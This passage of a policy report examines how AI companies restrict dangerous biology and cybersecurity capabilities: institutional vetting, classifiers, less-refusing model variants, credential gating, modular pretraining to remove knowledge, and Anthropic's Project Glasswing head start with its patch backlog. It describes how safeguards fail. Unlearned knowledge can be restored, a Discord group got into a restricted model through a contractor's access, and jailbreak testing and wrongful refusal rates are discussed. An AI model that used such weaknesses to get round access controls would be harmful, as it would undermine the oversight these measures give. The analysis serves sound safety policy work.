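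Biology also differs from cybersecurity in timing. If a security model finds a dangerous flaw, the software's maker can often release a patch within days. Protecting a population from a new pathogen takes much longer, and even the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. An AI company may also hear about a break-in soon after it happens, check its records and close the account. Someone planning a biological attack might stop using the model months or years before causing any harm. By then, the company would probably have deleted the records if monitoring had flagged nothing at the time.

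A biological attack requires materials, equipment and skilled lab work, which the AI company can't see. Its monitoring is therefore less informative than it is for a cyberattack, which an AI agent can carry out from start to finish where the company can watch. But the physical work also gives other people a chance to intervene. Suppliers can question an order, and colleagues can notice an experiment that doesn't belong in the laboratory.

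### Why companies trust institutions

An institution is a more useful partner than a verified individual because it can inspect the laboratory, check its freezers and ask a scientist what an experiment is for. It also has a licence, a reputation and grants to lose. OpenAI's test of whether a project fits the applicant's mission makes sense only for organisations, since a private person has no institutional mission.

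*Know Your Scientist* proposes a system based on this idea. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. Software would compare a biological tool's outputs with known dangerous sequences, and monitoring would flag behaviour that didn't match the declared research. The system is modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify their customers, refuse those under sanctions, and monitor their transactions.

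The comparison with banks is only partly reassuring. A bank sees the transfer it wants to prevent, but an AI company sees advice that may or may not lead to an experiment. Banks are also legally required to make these checks and can consult official lists of people they must turn away, while no comparable list exists of scientists an AI company should refuse.

Institutions can also be wrong about their own people. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person an institution would have vouched for. OpenAI requires insider controls and a named person in charge of safety, which address this risk but depend on colleagues noticing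 something wrong.

The institution itself may also be the source of the risk. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes. A laboratory in such a programme could have a valid registration, good security and a director willing to sign any assurance required. In one case Anthropic described, a scientist reportedly asked Claude for help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus, and writing grant proposals is a routine part of institutional science.

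### Design tools that anyone can download

Besides general-purpose models, scientists use specialised biological design tools, which predict the shape of a protein or propose a new one. Many of these tools are open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. In a wider survey of 375 tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

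Vetting users of Claude or GPT-Rosalind does not restrict people who run open-source biology tools themselves. Claude can also use such tools, and in Anthropic's protein-design tests it filled the expert's role of choosing and combining them. In just under four weeks, Claude then made more than 30 of these tools run about four times faster on average, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). Anthropic is publishing the improved code.

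Anthropic keeps its best model for protein design for vetted users while making the tools that model uses cheaper for everyone. The case for this is that the tools were already public and that using them well takes expertise a novice lacks. Cost was also an obstacle for honest researchers, since Anthropic's earlier work had budgeted up to $10,000 of computing for Claude on each target. But the cheaper the tools become, the more the restriction depends on expertise staying scarce, and other general-purpose models may soon supply that expertise.

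Proposals for managed access would bring the riskiest specialised tools under rules like those for GPT-Rosalind. Under a system such as the one in *Know Your Scientist*, the developer would run the tool on its own servers and admit scientists whose institutions vouched for them. Managed access can't recall tools that people have already downloaded. It would also burden the university groups that build many of these tools, because a ten-person laboratory has no department to review applications. The scientists who protested over AlphaFold 3 would also object, since they wanted code they could inspect and test.

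Another approach is to control the data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, the genetic model it released in 2025. As intended, the model was poor at predicting such viruses. Later that year, Black and colleagues showed in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* that further training on viral data could restore some of the missing ability. Leaving data out therefore works better against casual users than against people with the skill to retrain a model.

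*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a February 2026 article in *Science*, proposed restricting the data itself. It would sort biological data into levels according to how much they could help someone build a dangerous model. Most data would stay open. Researchers would have to use secure computing environments to work with the most sensitive new data, such as measurements that link changes in a virus to how it spreads. This would apply access by use before a model exists. It would be most effective for unpublished data, because existing databases have already been widely copied.

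### How much models help an attacker

Restrictions this strict need good evidence that the models would make a difference. Anthropic's planning trials, described earlier, found a large effect on written plans, but Anthropic warned that such plans leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. Its eight-person laboratory pilot found no effect. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Claude rose within a year from below the level of leading experts to comfortably above it, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

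Two larger studies in early 2026 found a similar split between computer work and bench work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into a group with AI models and a group with only the internet, and gave them laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in virology work. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that models made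 success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

The laboratory trial is the best evidence so far that people can know what to do without being able to do it. It counts against the claim that a mid-2025 model could turn a beginner into a competent virologist over a summer. It is much less informative about the models of December 2026, or about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step. Because so few novices finished in either group, the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

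Anthropic now tests mainly whether its models could help experts. It already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Its next risk level covers models that could replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work. To test for this, Anthropic had experts try to draw out dangerous help, ran automated tests, and held a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but below that level.

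MCNAIR, which published an outside review of this finding, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the higher level dated from May 2026, about three months before Mythos 5.1 came out. In 2025 Anthropic said there was "healthy debate" inside the company about the size of the risk, and even about whether anyone can usefully estimate it.

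## How one model can offer different users different abilities

A company that has approved a user still needs a technical way to treat that user differently from everyone else. It can adjust the filters around a model, offer a version trained to refuse fewer requests, or control what knowledge the model contains.

| Technique | What an approved user gets | Extra cost | The ability in the version for everyone else |
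|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | The same model with fewer blocks | About 1% more computing in Anthropic's most efficient system | Still there, behind the filter |
| Permissive variant | A version trained to refuse less | Another version to train, test and run | Still there, behind refusals and filters |
| Data filtering | A model trained on more material | A full training run for each set of abilities | Much weaker, because the model never saw the material |
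| Unlearning | A copy that still has the ability | Further training and another copy for each set | Suppressed, but fairly easy to restore |
| Removable modules | The same model with a module switched on | A slightly larger model | About as weak as with filtering, in small research models |

### Classifiers and the rarity of attackers

A classifier gives each request a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it blocks or redirects the request. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also more innocent people. Choosing the threshold is hard mainly because attackers are rare.

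Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the harmless ones. That is 950 malicious requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 22 is malicious. These numbers are invented, but any classifier that looks for something rare has this problem.

Approval helps because false positives are concentrated among security professionals, who send a small share of all requests but a large share of those that look like attacks. Suppose that approved users send 50,000 of the million requests. They account for 15,000 of the false positives but only 20 of the malicious requests, because vetting has kept most attackers out. A flagged request then has about a one in 790 chance of being malicious if it comes from an approved user, and about a one in six chance if it comes from anyone else.

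The company could reasonably ignore the flag in the first case and act on it in the second. It could also afford to be stricter with unapproved users. Suppose that a lower threshold catches 99% of their malicious requests but doubles their false positives:

| Policy | Malicious requests blocked | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 950 | 50 | 19,980 |
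| No blocking of approved users | 931 | 69 | 4,980 |
| No blocking of approved users, stricter threshold for others | 970 | 30 | 9,960 |

The last policy misses fewer attacks than the first and blocks half as many harmless requests, but this advantage depends on the vetting. If approved accounts sent 200 of the malicious requests, because of stolen passwords or careless reviews, exempting those accounts would let through 190 requests the classifier would have caught. Being stricter with everyone else could stop at most 40 more malicious requests.

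A company can limit that damage by lifting only some of the blocks. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which predates the October tiers, divides blocked requests into two categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have almost no defensive purpose and stay blocked for everyone. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, are open to approved users. Honest professionals lose little from the remaining blocks, which still apply to anyone who steals an approved account.

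The company can also change which activities it blocks for the public. Opus 5's classifiers let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but they block penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs. Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. It separately made a similar cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks. Approval may also become less all-or-nothing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions work on considering "a range of account trust signals", but doesn't list them.

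### How precise and how cheap

The example's invented false positive rate of 2% is far higher than the best published rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the newest system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, the company would block about 500 harmless requests instead of 19,980, and most of the requests it blocked would be malicious.

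However, Anthropic developed these classifiers mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and very few honest users need that help. A cybersecurity classifier has to look for activities that many people do for a living. Anthropic's billing rules suggest that this is harder. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

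False positives can also come from material the user didn't write. The classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A security analyst who asks for a summary of a report might trigger a fallback because of the report's contents.

The extra computing that classifiers need used to be a serious objection to them. Anthropic's first version added 23.7% to the computing a model required. Reading each answer together with the request that prompted it made the system much harder to defeat, but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic solved this with two stages. A probe, which is a small calculation on the numbers a model already produces as it works, screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a more powerful classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check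 instead of a refusal. The system adds about 1% to the computing required, and in over 1,700 hours of trying to defeat it, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

Opus 5 uses this two-stage design, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a similar one, in which a probe passes some cases to a more expensive language model. Two thresholds determine how many cases the probe passes on, so the developer can choose how much to spend.

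### Versions that refuse less

Relaxing a classifier doesn't help if the model itself refuses, which is why Daybreak Blue made little difference to the hardest security requests. A permissive variant is trained further to change the model's own behaviour.

GPT-5.5 already had most of GPT-5.5-Cyber's ability, and OpenAI's additional training mainly made the variant less likely to refuse requests that call for it. Offering the variant separately therefore leaves the ability in the public model, where OpenAI still relies on refusals and classifiers to restrict its use.

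A variant is also another model that the developer has to train, test and replace whenever the main model improves. It is hard to adjust for individual customers. A developer that wants to let one customer analyse malware but not write exploits can keep a classifier on for exploits, but a variant trained to do both will do both for anyone with access. OpenAI pairs its variant with stronger verification and monitoring for misuse, which can enforce some of these limits without changing the model.

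Anthropic instead keeps the same models at every tier and adjusts the safeguards, which is simpler to run and easier to reverse. But the models may still refuse some requests from approved users because of their training.

### Matching answers to credentials

These programmes mostly decide in advance what a customer may do. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul proposes checking credentials when a particular answer calls for them. The system would work in four steps:

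1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
2. The company decides what verification each category requires.
3. While the model is producing an answer, the system checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does and the user lacks the right credential, the system limits the answer or asks the user to get verified.

In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system's response depends on how confident it is. It might refuse a clear case and name the missing credential, but answer a borderline one after an extra safety review and log it in more detail.

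Existing lists of dangerous organisms and compounds are too broad for deciding which abilities to offer which users. Experts would have to break the knowledge needed to work with a dangerous pathogen into separate pieces, then judge how often each piece is used for harmless and harmful ends. Wybitul points to the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that this is sometimes possible, since it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

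Some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that honest scientists also need, so a category strict enough to stop the project would stop the scientists too. Wybitul also concedes that some countries have no equivalent of the certificates he has in mind, and suggests that companies approve researchers there by hand in the meantime. When he wrote, nobody had tested any of the proposed methods for sorting answers into risk categories.

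His argument about the burden on users is also dated. He estimated extra friction on 0.85% of queries and thought companies would probably accept it, because classifiers at the time wrongly refused about 0.5%. Anthropic's newer rate of wrong refusals is a tenth of that, but a less crude system than he assumed should do well by that standard too.

A more basic weakness is that the system matches a credential to a topic but doesn't check what the user is working on. Someone with a biosafety certificate would get the same answer whether they were working on a vaccine or a weapon. To restrict access by use, a company would also have to monitor users and require them to declare their purpose, as current programmes do.

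### Removing the knowledge

Classifiers, refusals and credentials all leave the dangerous knowledge inside the model. A company could instead filter it out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did for Evo 2 with viruses that infect people. But a model that learned little virology is as unhelpful to a vaccine laboratory as to an attacker, so the company would need to train a second model for the laboratory. Covering every combination of four sensitive fields would take 16 models, and training that many frontier models would be prohibitively expensive.

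Unlearning means training a finished model further to make it worse in one field. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but it tends to hide the model's knowledge of that field instead of removing it.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get the effect of many filtered models from one training run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the research.

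A language model consists of many layers, each of which transforms numbers passed to it by the layer below. For each sensitive field, GRAM adds a small module to every layer, alongside the large general-purpose part, or core. The output of a layer is then

core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cybersecurity(x) + …

where x is the input to the layer and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

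The training keeps specialised knowledge separate from general knowledge. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the core and the virology module to predict the next word. The virology module always learns from the paper, but the core learns from it only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, the core learns, and a random module is occasionally switched on so that the core works well with or without it. After training, the company can switch off the virology module, which removes most of the model's specialised knowledge of virology.

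Developers choose how often the core learns from sensitive text. The separation is cleanest if it never does, but the model is then somewhat worse at everything else. Always letting the core learn from this text improves general performance but leaks much of the sensitive knowledge into the core.

### What the experiments found

The researchers compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. Their measure, the compute ratio, is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to predict text in a given field as well as the tested model. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good, and a ratio of 0.5 means the tested model is only as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training.

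The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a tiny model with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. In one story, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring noise outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

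| Compute ratio, children's stories | GRAM | Data filtering | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Topics removed | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Topics removed, after an attempt to restore them | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering on every measure. Unlearning looked only slightly worse at first, but when the researchers tried to restore the missing topics, the model regained nearly all of its ability in them.

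The next, more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering, but needed only one training run, while filtering took five to produce five versions of the model.

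A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in this test. The researchers trained a model without the sensitive data and then fitted a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each field. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once, whereas GRAM's modules could be combined without loss. This difference matters for an institution approved in two fields, which would need the add-ons for both at once.

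GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. Filtering only works if the developer knows which documents are about virology, and no one can label a huge training set perfectly. When the researchers removed half the labels, filtering and LoRA both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed fields, while GRAM had 0.60. Once a module starts to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

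The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM performed about as well as filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed fields. The two largest sizes had only one run each, so chance could have affected those results more.

### What would have to hold in a frontier model

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Several things would have to be true for GRAM to work in production.

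Removing a module would have to leave the model too weak to help an attacker, and a compute ratio can't establish that. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model is as good in the removed field as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A small research model is still poor at that stage, but a frontier model might already be good enough to help an attacker. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models fall further behind in relative terms but are still better at the removed skills in absolute terms. The experiments also measured how well the models predicted text, so someone would have to test what a frontier model could do with a module removed.

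The sensitive ability would also have to be separable from the model's other abilities. Anthropic's Opus models give some evidence on whether this is possible for cybersecurity. ITPro reported that Anthropic tried to reduce cybersecurity abilities while training Opus 4.7. Anthropic also avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but the model improved at them anyway as it became more capable in general. In one test, according to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but it produced working exploits for only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The ability to find flaws seems to come with general coding skill, while the ability to exploit them seems to depend more on special training.

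Withholding practice tasks is different from isolating knowledge, so this is only a rough guide to what GRAM would do. But the GRAM experiment probably avoided the hardest part of the problem, because its cybersecurity data consisted of research papers and nearly all the ordinary code went into the core. A model can learn from ordinary code how to spot bugs, and removing the cybersecurity module would not remove that skill. Virology may be easier to isolate, since less everyday work depends on it.

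The separation would also have to survive later training. Developers train frontier models further to follow instructions and carry out long tasks, and nobody knows whether this would blur the boundaries between modules. Labelling would be harder too, because the researchers removed labels at random, while a real developer would tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as a passage on viruses in a general medical textbook.

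A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself, or learn it from papers that a user supplies. Roland and colleagues reply that this is still slower and costlier for the attacker, and that the developer of a hosted model can monitor what users give it to read. This is a fair answer for hosted models, though the company still needs classifiers. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because nobody can monitor what people give a model to read once they have downloaded it. GRAM otherwise looks especially useful for open-weight models, since a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights.

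## Does restricted release give defenders a useful head start?

All of these techniques let a company give some users a dangerous capability before others get it. In 2025, researchers who argued for doing this deliberately called the strategy differential access. The strategy is to shape who can use an AI system's strongest cybersecurity capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The defenders' head start is the time during which they have a capability and most attackers do not.

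The researchers described three approaches, which get stricter as the model gets more dangerous:

- Promote access, for lower-risk abilities. The developer makes the model widely available, perhaps as open weights, and helps important defenders adopt it with money or early access.
- Manage access, for medium-risk abilities. The developer checks who its users are and controls which abilities each of them gets.
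- Deny by default, for the most dangerous abilities. Only a few closely vetted defenders get the model. At the extreme, a government might keep it and run practice attacks on other organisations' systems, so that they learn their weaknesses without ever using the model.

Defenders get some benefit under all three approaches. Refusing everybody doesn't stop attackers from stealing a model, building one or waiting for an open-weight equivalent, and it leaves defenders unprepared when that happens. The researchers suggested choosing which defenders get access by how much other people depend on them and whether they can use the model securely. These criteria can conflict, for example when a town depends on a water company that has nobody who can run the model.

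Anthropic's first release of Claude Mythos Preview was close to deny by default, and its October tiers are a form of managed access. The argument that such a release helps defenders has five premises:

1. The capability makes a real difference to finding or exploiting flaws.
2. Defenders who get it first will use it.
3. Their fixes reach users before attackers catch up.
4. The restriction keeps attackers out for that long.
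5. The delay costs everyone else less than it saves.

There is good evidence that defenders use the capability. The evidence that fixes reach users in time is much weaker.

### What the partners found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose software the internet and other essential services depend on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), after a month most of these partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. High and critical are the top two of four severity ratings.

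Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the public model Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One partner, a bank, used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

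On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Most provide critical infrastructure, and the new group covered power, water, healthcare and communications much better than the original one. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

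Defenders clearly used Mythos, but it is less clear that they needed this particular model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier objected that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, and said it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The Firefox comparison can't settle whether he is right, because Mozilla searched two different versions of the browser and may have searched harder the second time.

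Other tests favour Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges. It also scored highest on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, whereas Schneier was writing about finding them. He may be close to right about that, since Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. The later comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 fits this, as Mythos 5 was clearly ahead only at writing exploits.

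So a restriction on Mythos-class models withholds the ability to exploit flaws more than the ability to find them. This suits the purpose fairly well, because a defender can fix many flaws without a full exploit, while an attacker can do little without one. But it also means that much of the defensive work credited to restricted access could have started with models that anyone can use.

### From a finding to an installed patch

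A flaw remains dangerous until people are running corrected software. Each Glasswing partner handles this privately for closed software. Anthropic does its own scanning of open-source software and publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

Claude first lists possible software vulnerabilities. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce them, judge how severe they are, and write reports for each project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The maintainers write and release a patch, which users then have to install.

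| Stage | Total at 2 November 2026 | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Every candidate, before any human check |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings that the outside firms judged real, out of 6,376 reviewed |
| Disclosed | 5,087 | Findings reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them directly by Anthropic |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers have since fixed |
| Installed | No count | Users running the corrected software |

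Nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed most of the 37,966 findings, so the fall to 629 doesn't mean that most of them were wrong. The firms judged 94.2% of those they reviewed to be real. That rate somewhat overstates Claude's success, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also says that it and the firms have confirmed many more bugs than they have had the capacity to report.

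The pace of patching is more worrying than the total. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, quoted the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, while maintainers patched about 100. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws therefore roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 100 patches a month, clearing it would take almost four years even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

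In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a finder publishes a flaw, so many patches would arrive soon. Anthropic was probably undercounting the patches, because maintainers don't always announce them. And the reports were adding work for people who already had too much.

The 90-day period no longer explains many of the unpatched flaws. Even if every patch up to November had gone to a flaw reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Anthropic may have removed some of them from its count, since its *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company has stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates and some that it withdrew. Unannounced fixes would also reduce the number still unpatched. But overwork among maintainers looks like the main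 reason for the delay. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Patching goes much faster when a company is fixing its own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its scanning tool, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic says this is because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who have to work through a formal disclosure process. The flaws in the companies' code may also have been easier to fix, so the comparison is rough.

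Outsiders who have checked Anthropic's figures have found inconsistencies. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck, compared the two about five months into the project. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had relied on AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of findings, so either one supports the conclusion that patching is slow.

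The severity ratings matter more, because Glasswing's headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws may be too high, depending on who rated them. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also recalls the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl. Of the five vulnerabilities Mythos reported in curl, one was real, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

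There is no count for the last stage, when users install the patch. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. A capable attacker gains most during this delay, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the maintainer changed. In its April tests, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for known flaws that many users had not yet patched. Once attackers have a similar model, each patch will protect people who update quickly but put everyone else in more danger. A head start that ends when maintainers release their patches is therefore too short. The industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to update.

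### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and maintainers fix 800 a month. In a six-month head start, they would fix 4,800. If the programme left out half the maintainers, and that half would have done half the work, the rest would fix 2,400.

| Invented scenario | Fixed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, all maintainers included | 4,800 | 5,200 |
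| Six months, half the maintainers left out | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| Six months, twice as many flaws found | 4,800 | 15,200 |
| Six months, patching twice as fast | 9,600 | 400 |
| Thirteen days, all maintainers included | About 350 | About 9,650 |

In this example, finding twice as many flaws doesn't increase the number fixed, but doubling the speed of patching gets nearly all the flaws on the list fixed. Glasswing began as an effort to find flaws, and in June Anthropic said that it would gradually shift its support towards reporting flaws, fixing them and deploying the patches. Many partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches.

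The example understates the value of a head start because it treats all flaws as equal. Attackers with a similar model would probably first find many of the same flaws that defenders found, so fixing those flaws helps more than the totals indicate. Without that overlap, having 5,200 open flaws instead of 10,000 might make little difference, because an attacker needs only one way in.

There is some evidence of this overlap. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck gives the example of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. Another security company, AISLE, found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases support fixing the obvious flaws first. They also show that people outside Glasswing were finding the same flaws at the same time, and some of those people could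 have been attackers.

### Whether the restriction held

The group of outsiders described earlier, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the members met in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service. They guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story, about two weeks after the launch.

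Anthropic said on 22 April it had found no evidence of activity beyond its outside suppliers or of any effect on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The incident apparently did little direct harm, since the group did not use the model for attacks, but it counts against the restriction. The group got in with a contractor's access and a good guess, and for two weeks Anthropic's monitoring did not shut them out.

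David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the Discord group's access "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have broken in, but this was a guess based on how easily the Discord group succeeded, and he offered no direct evidence. His point about numbers is stronger, because each organisation that joins can fix more flaws but also adds people who might leak access. Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June.

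How much a leak matters depends on what gets out. The Discord group was using a hosted model, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it found out. If someone stole the weights, Anthropic could not take them back, and defenders would lose their head start over the thief and anyone the thief shared them with. The list of undisclosed flaws is also worth stealing, because someone with the details of thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities would hardly need the model.

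A government can also interrupt a head start, as the United States did in June when it ordered all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended.

### How soon rivals caught up

Attackers don't need to break into Mythos if they can get an equally capable model elsewhere. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. By that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

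OpenAI reached that level sooner than predicted, releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three months after the forecast and five months after Glasswing began. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and its results on newer flaws put it at least in the same class as Mythos Preview, which led that benchmark in May. Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. It considered Argon dangerous enough to hold back from the public, but that doesn't establish that Argon equals Mythos at writing exploits.

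It is too early to call Anthropic's forecast wrong, because it was about "many" companies, not two, and the period it named runs until June 2027. But it was too generous as a guide to how long defenders would have before the first rival arrived. Anyone who planned around December, the earliest date in the forecast, would have been three months late.

The other half of Anthropic's warning has not come true at OpenAI or Google, which both released their models with safeguards and kept the most permissive versions for approved defenders. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5 in June, so vetted organisations had exclusive access to Mythos-class models for less than three months.

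Defenders still had an advantage after that point, because a member of the public who asks Fable or Astra to write an exploit should get a refusal or a weaker model. But their head start then depended on how well several companies' safeguards resist jailbreaks, rather than on limiting access to a short list of partners, so it can end when the weakest safeguard fails.

Open-weight models would end the head start more thoroughly, because their developers can't enforce safeguards once people have downloaded the models. Once an open-weight model can do what Mythos Preview did in April, the remaining unpatched flaws are exposed to anyone with suitable hardware.

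General benchmarks are a poor guide to when this will happen. If exploiting flaws takes more special training than finding them, as the Opus results suggest, an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview at finding flaws well before matching it at exploiting them. In that case, it would be useful to measure the lag separately for each ability.

If an open-weight model reached the level of Mythos Preview in April 2027, a year after Glasswing began, open-source maintainers working at their recent pace would by then have patched about 1,100 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Roughly 4,000 of the November reports would still be open, along with anything Anthropic reported in the meantime. A one-year lag would give Microsoft or Mozilla time to do a great deal, but it would be too short for volunteer maintainers.

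### Thirteen days with Gemini 4 Argon

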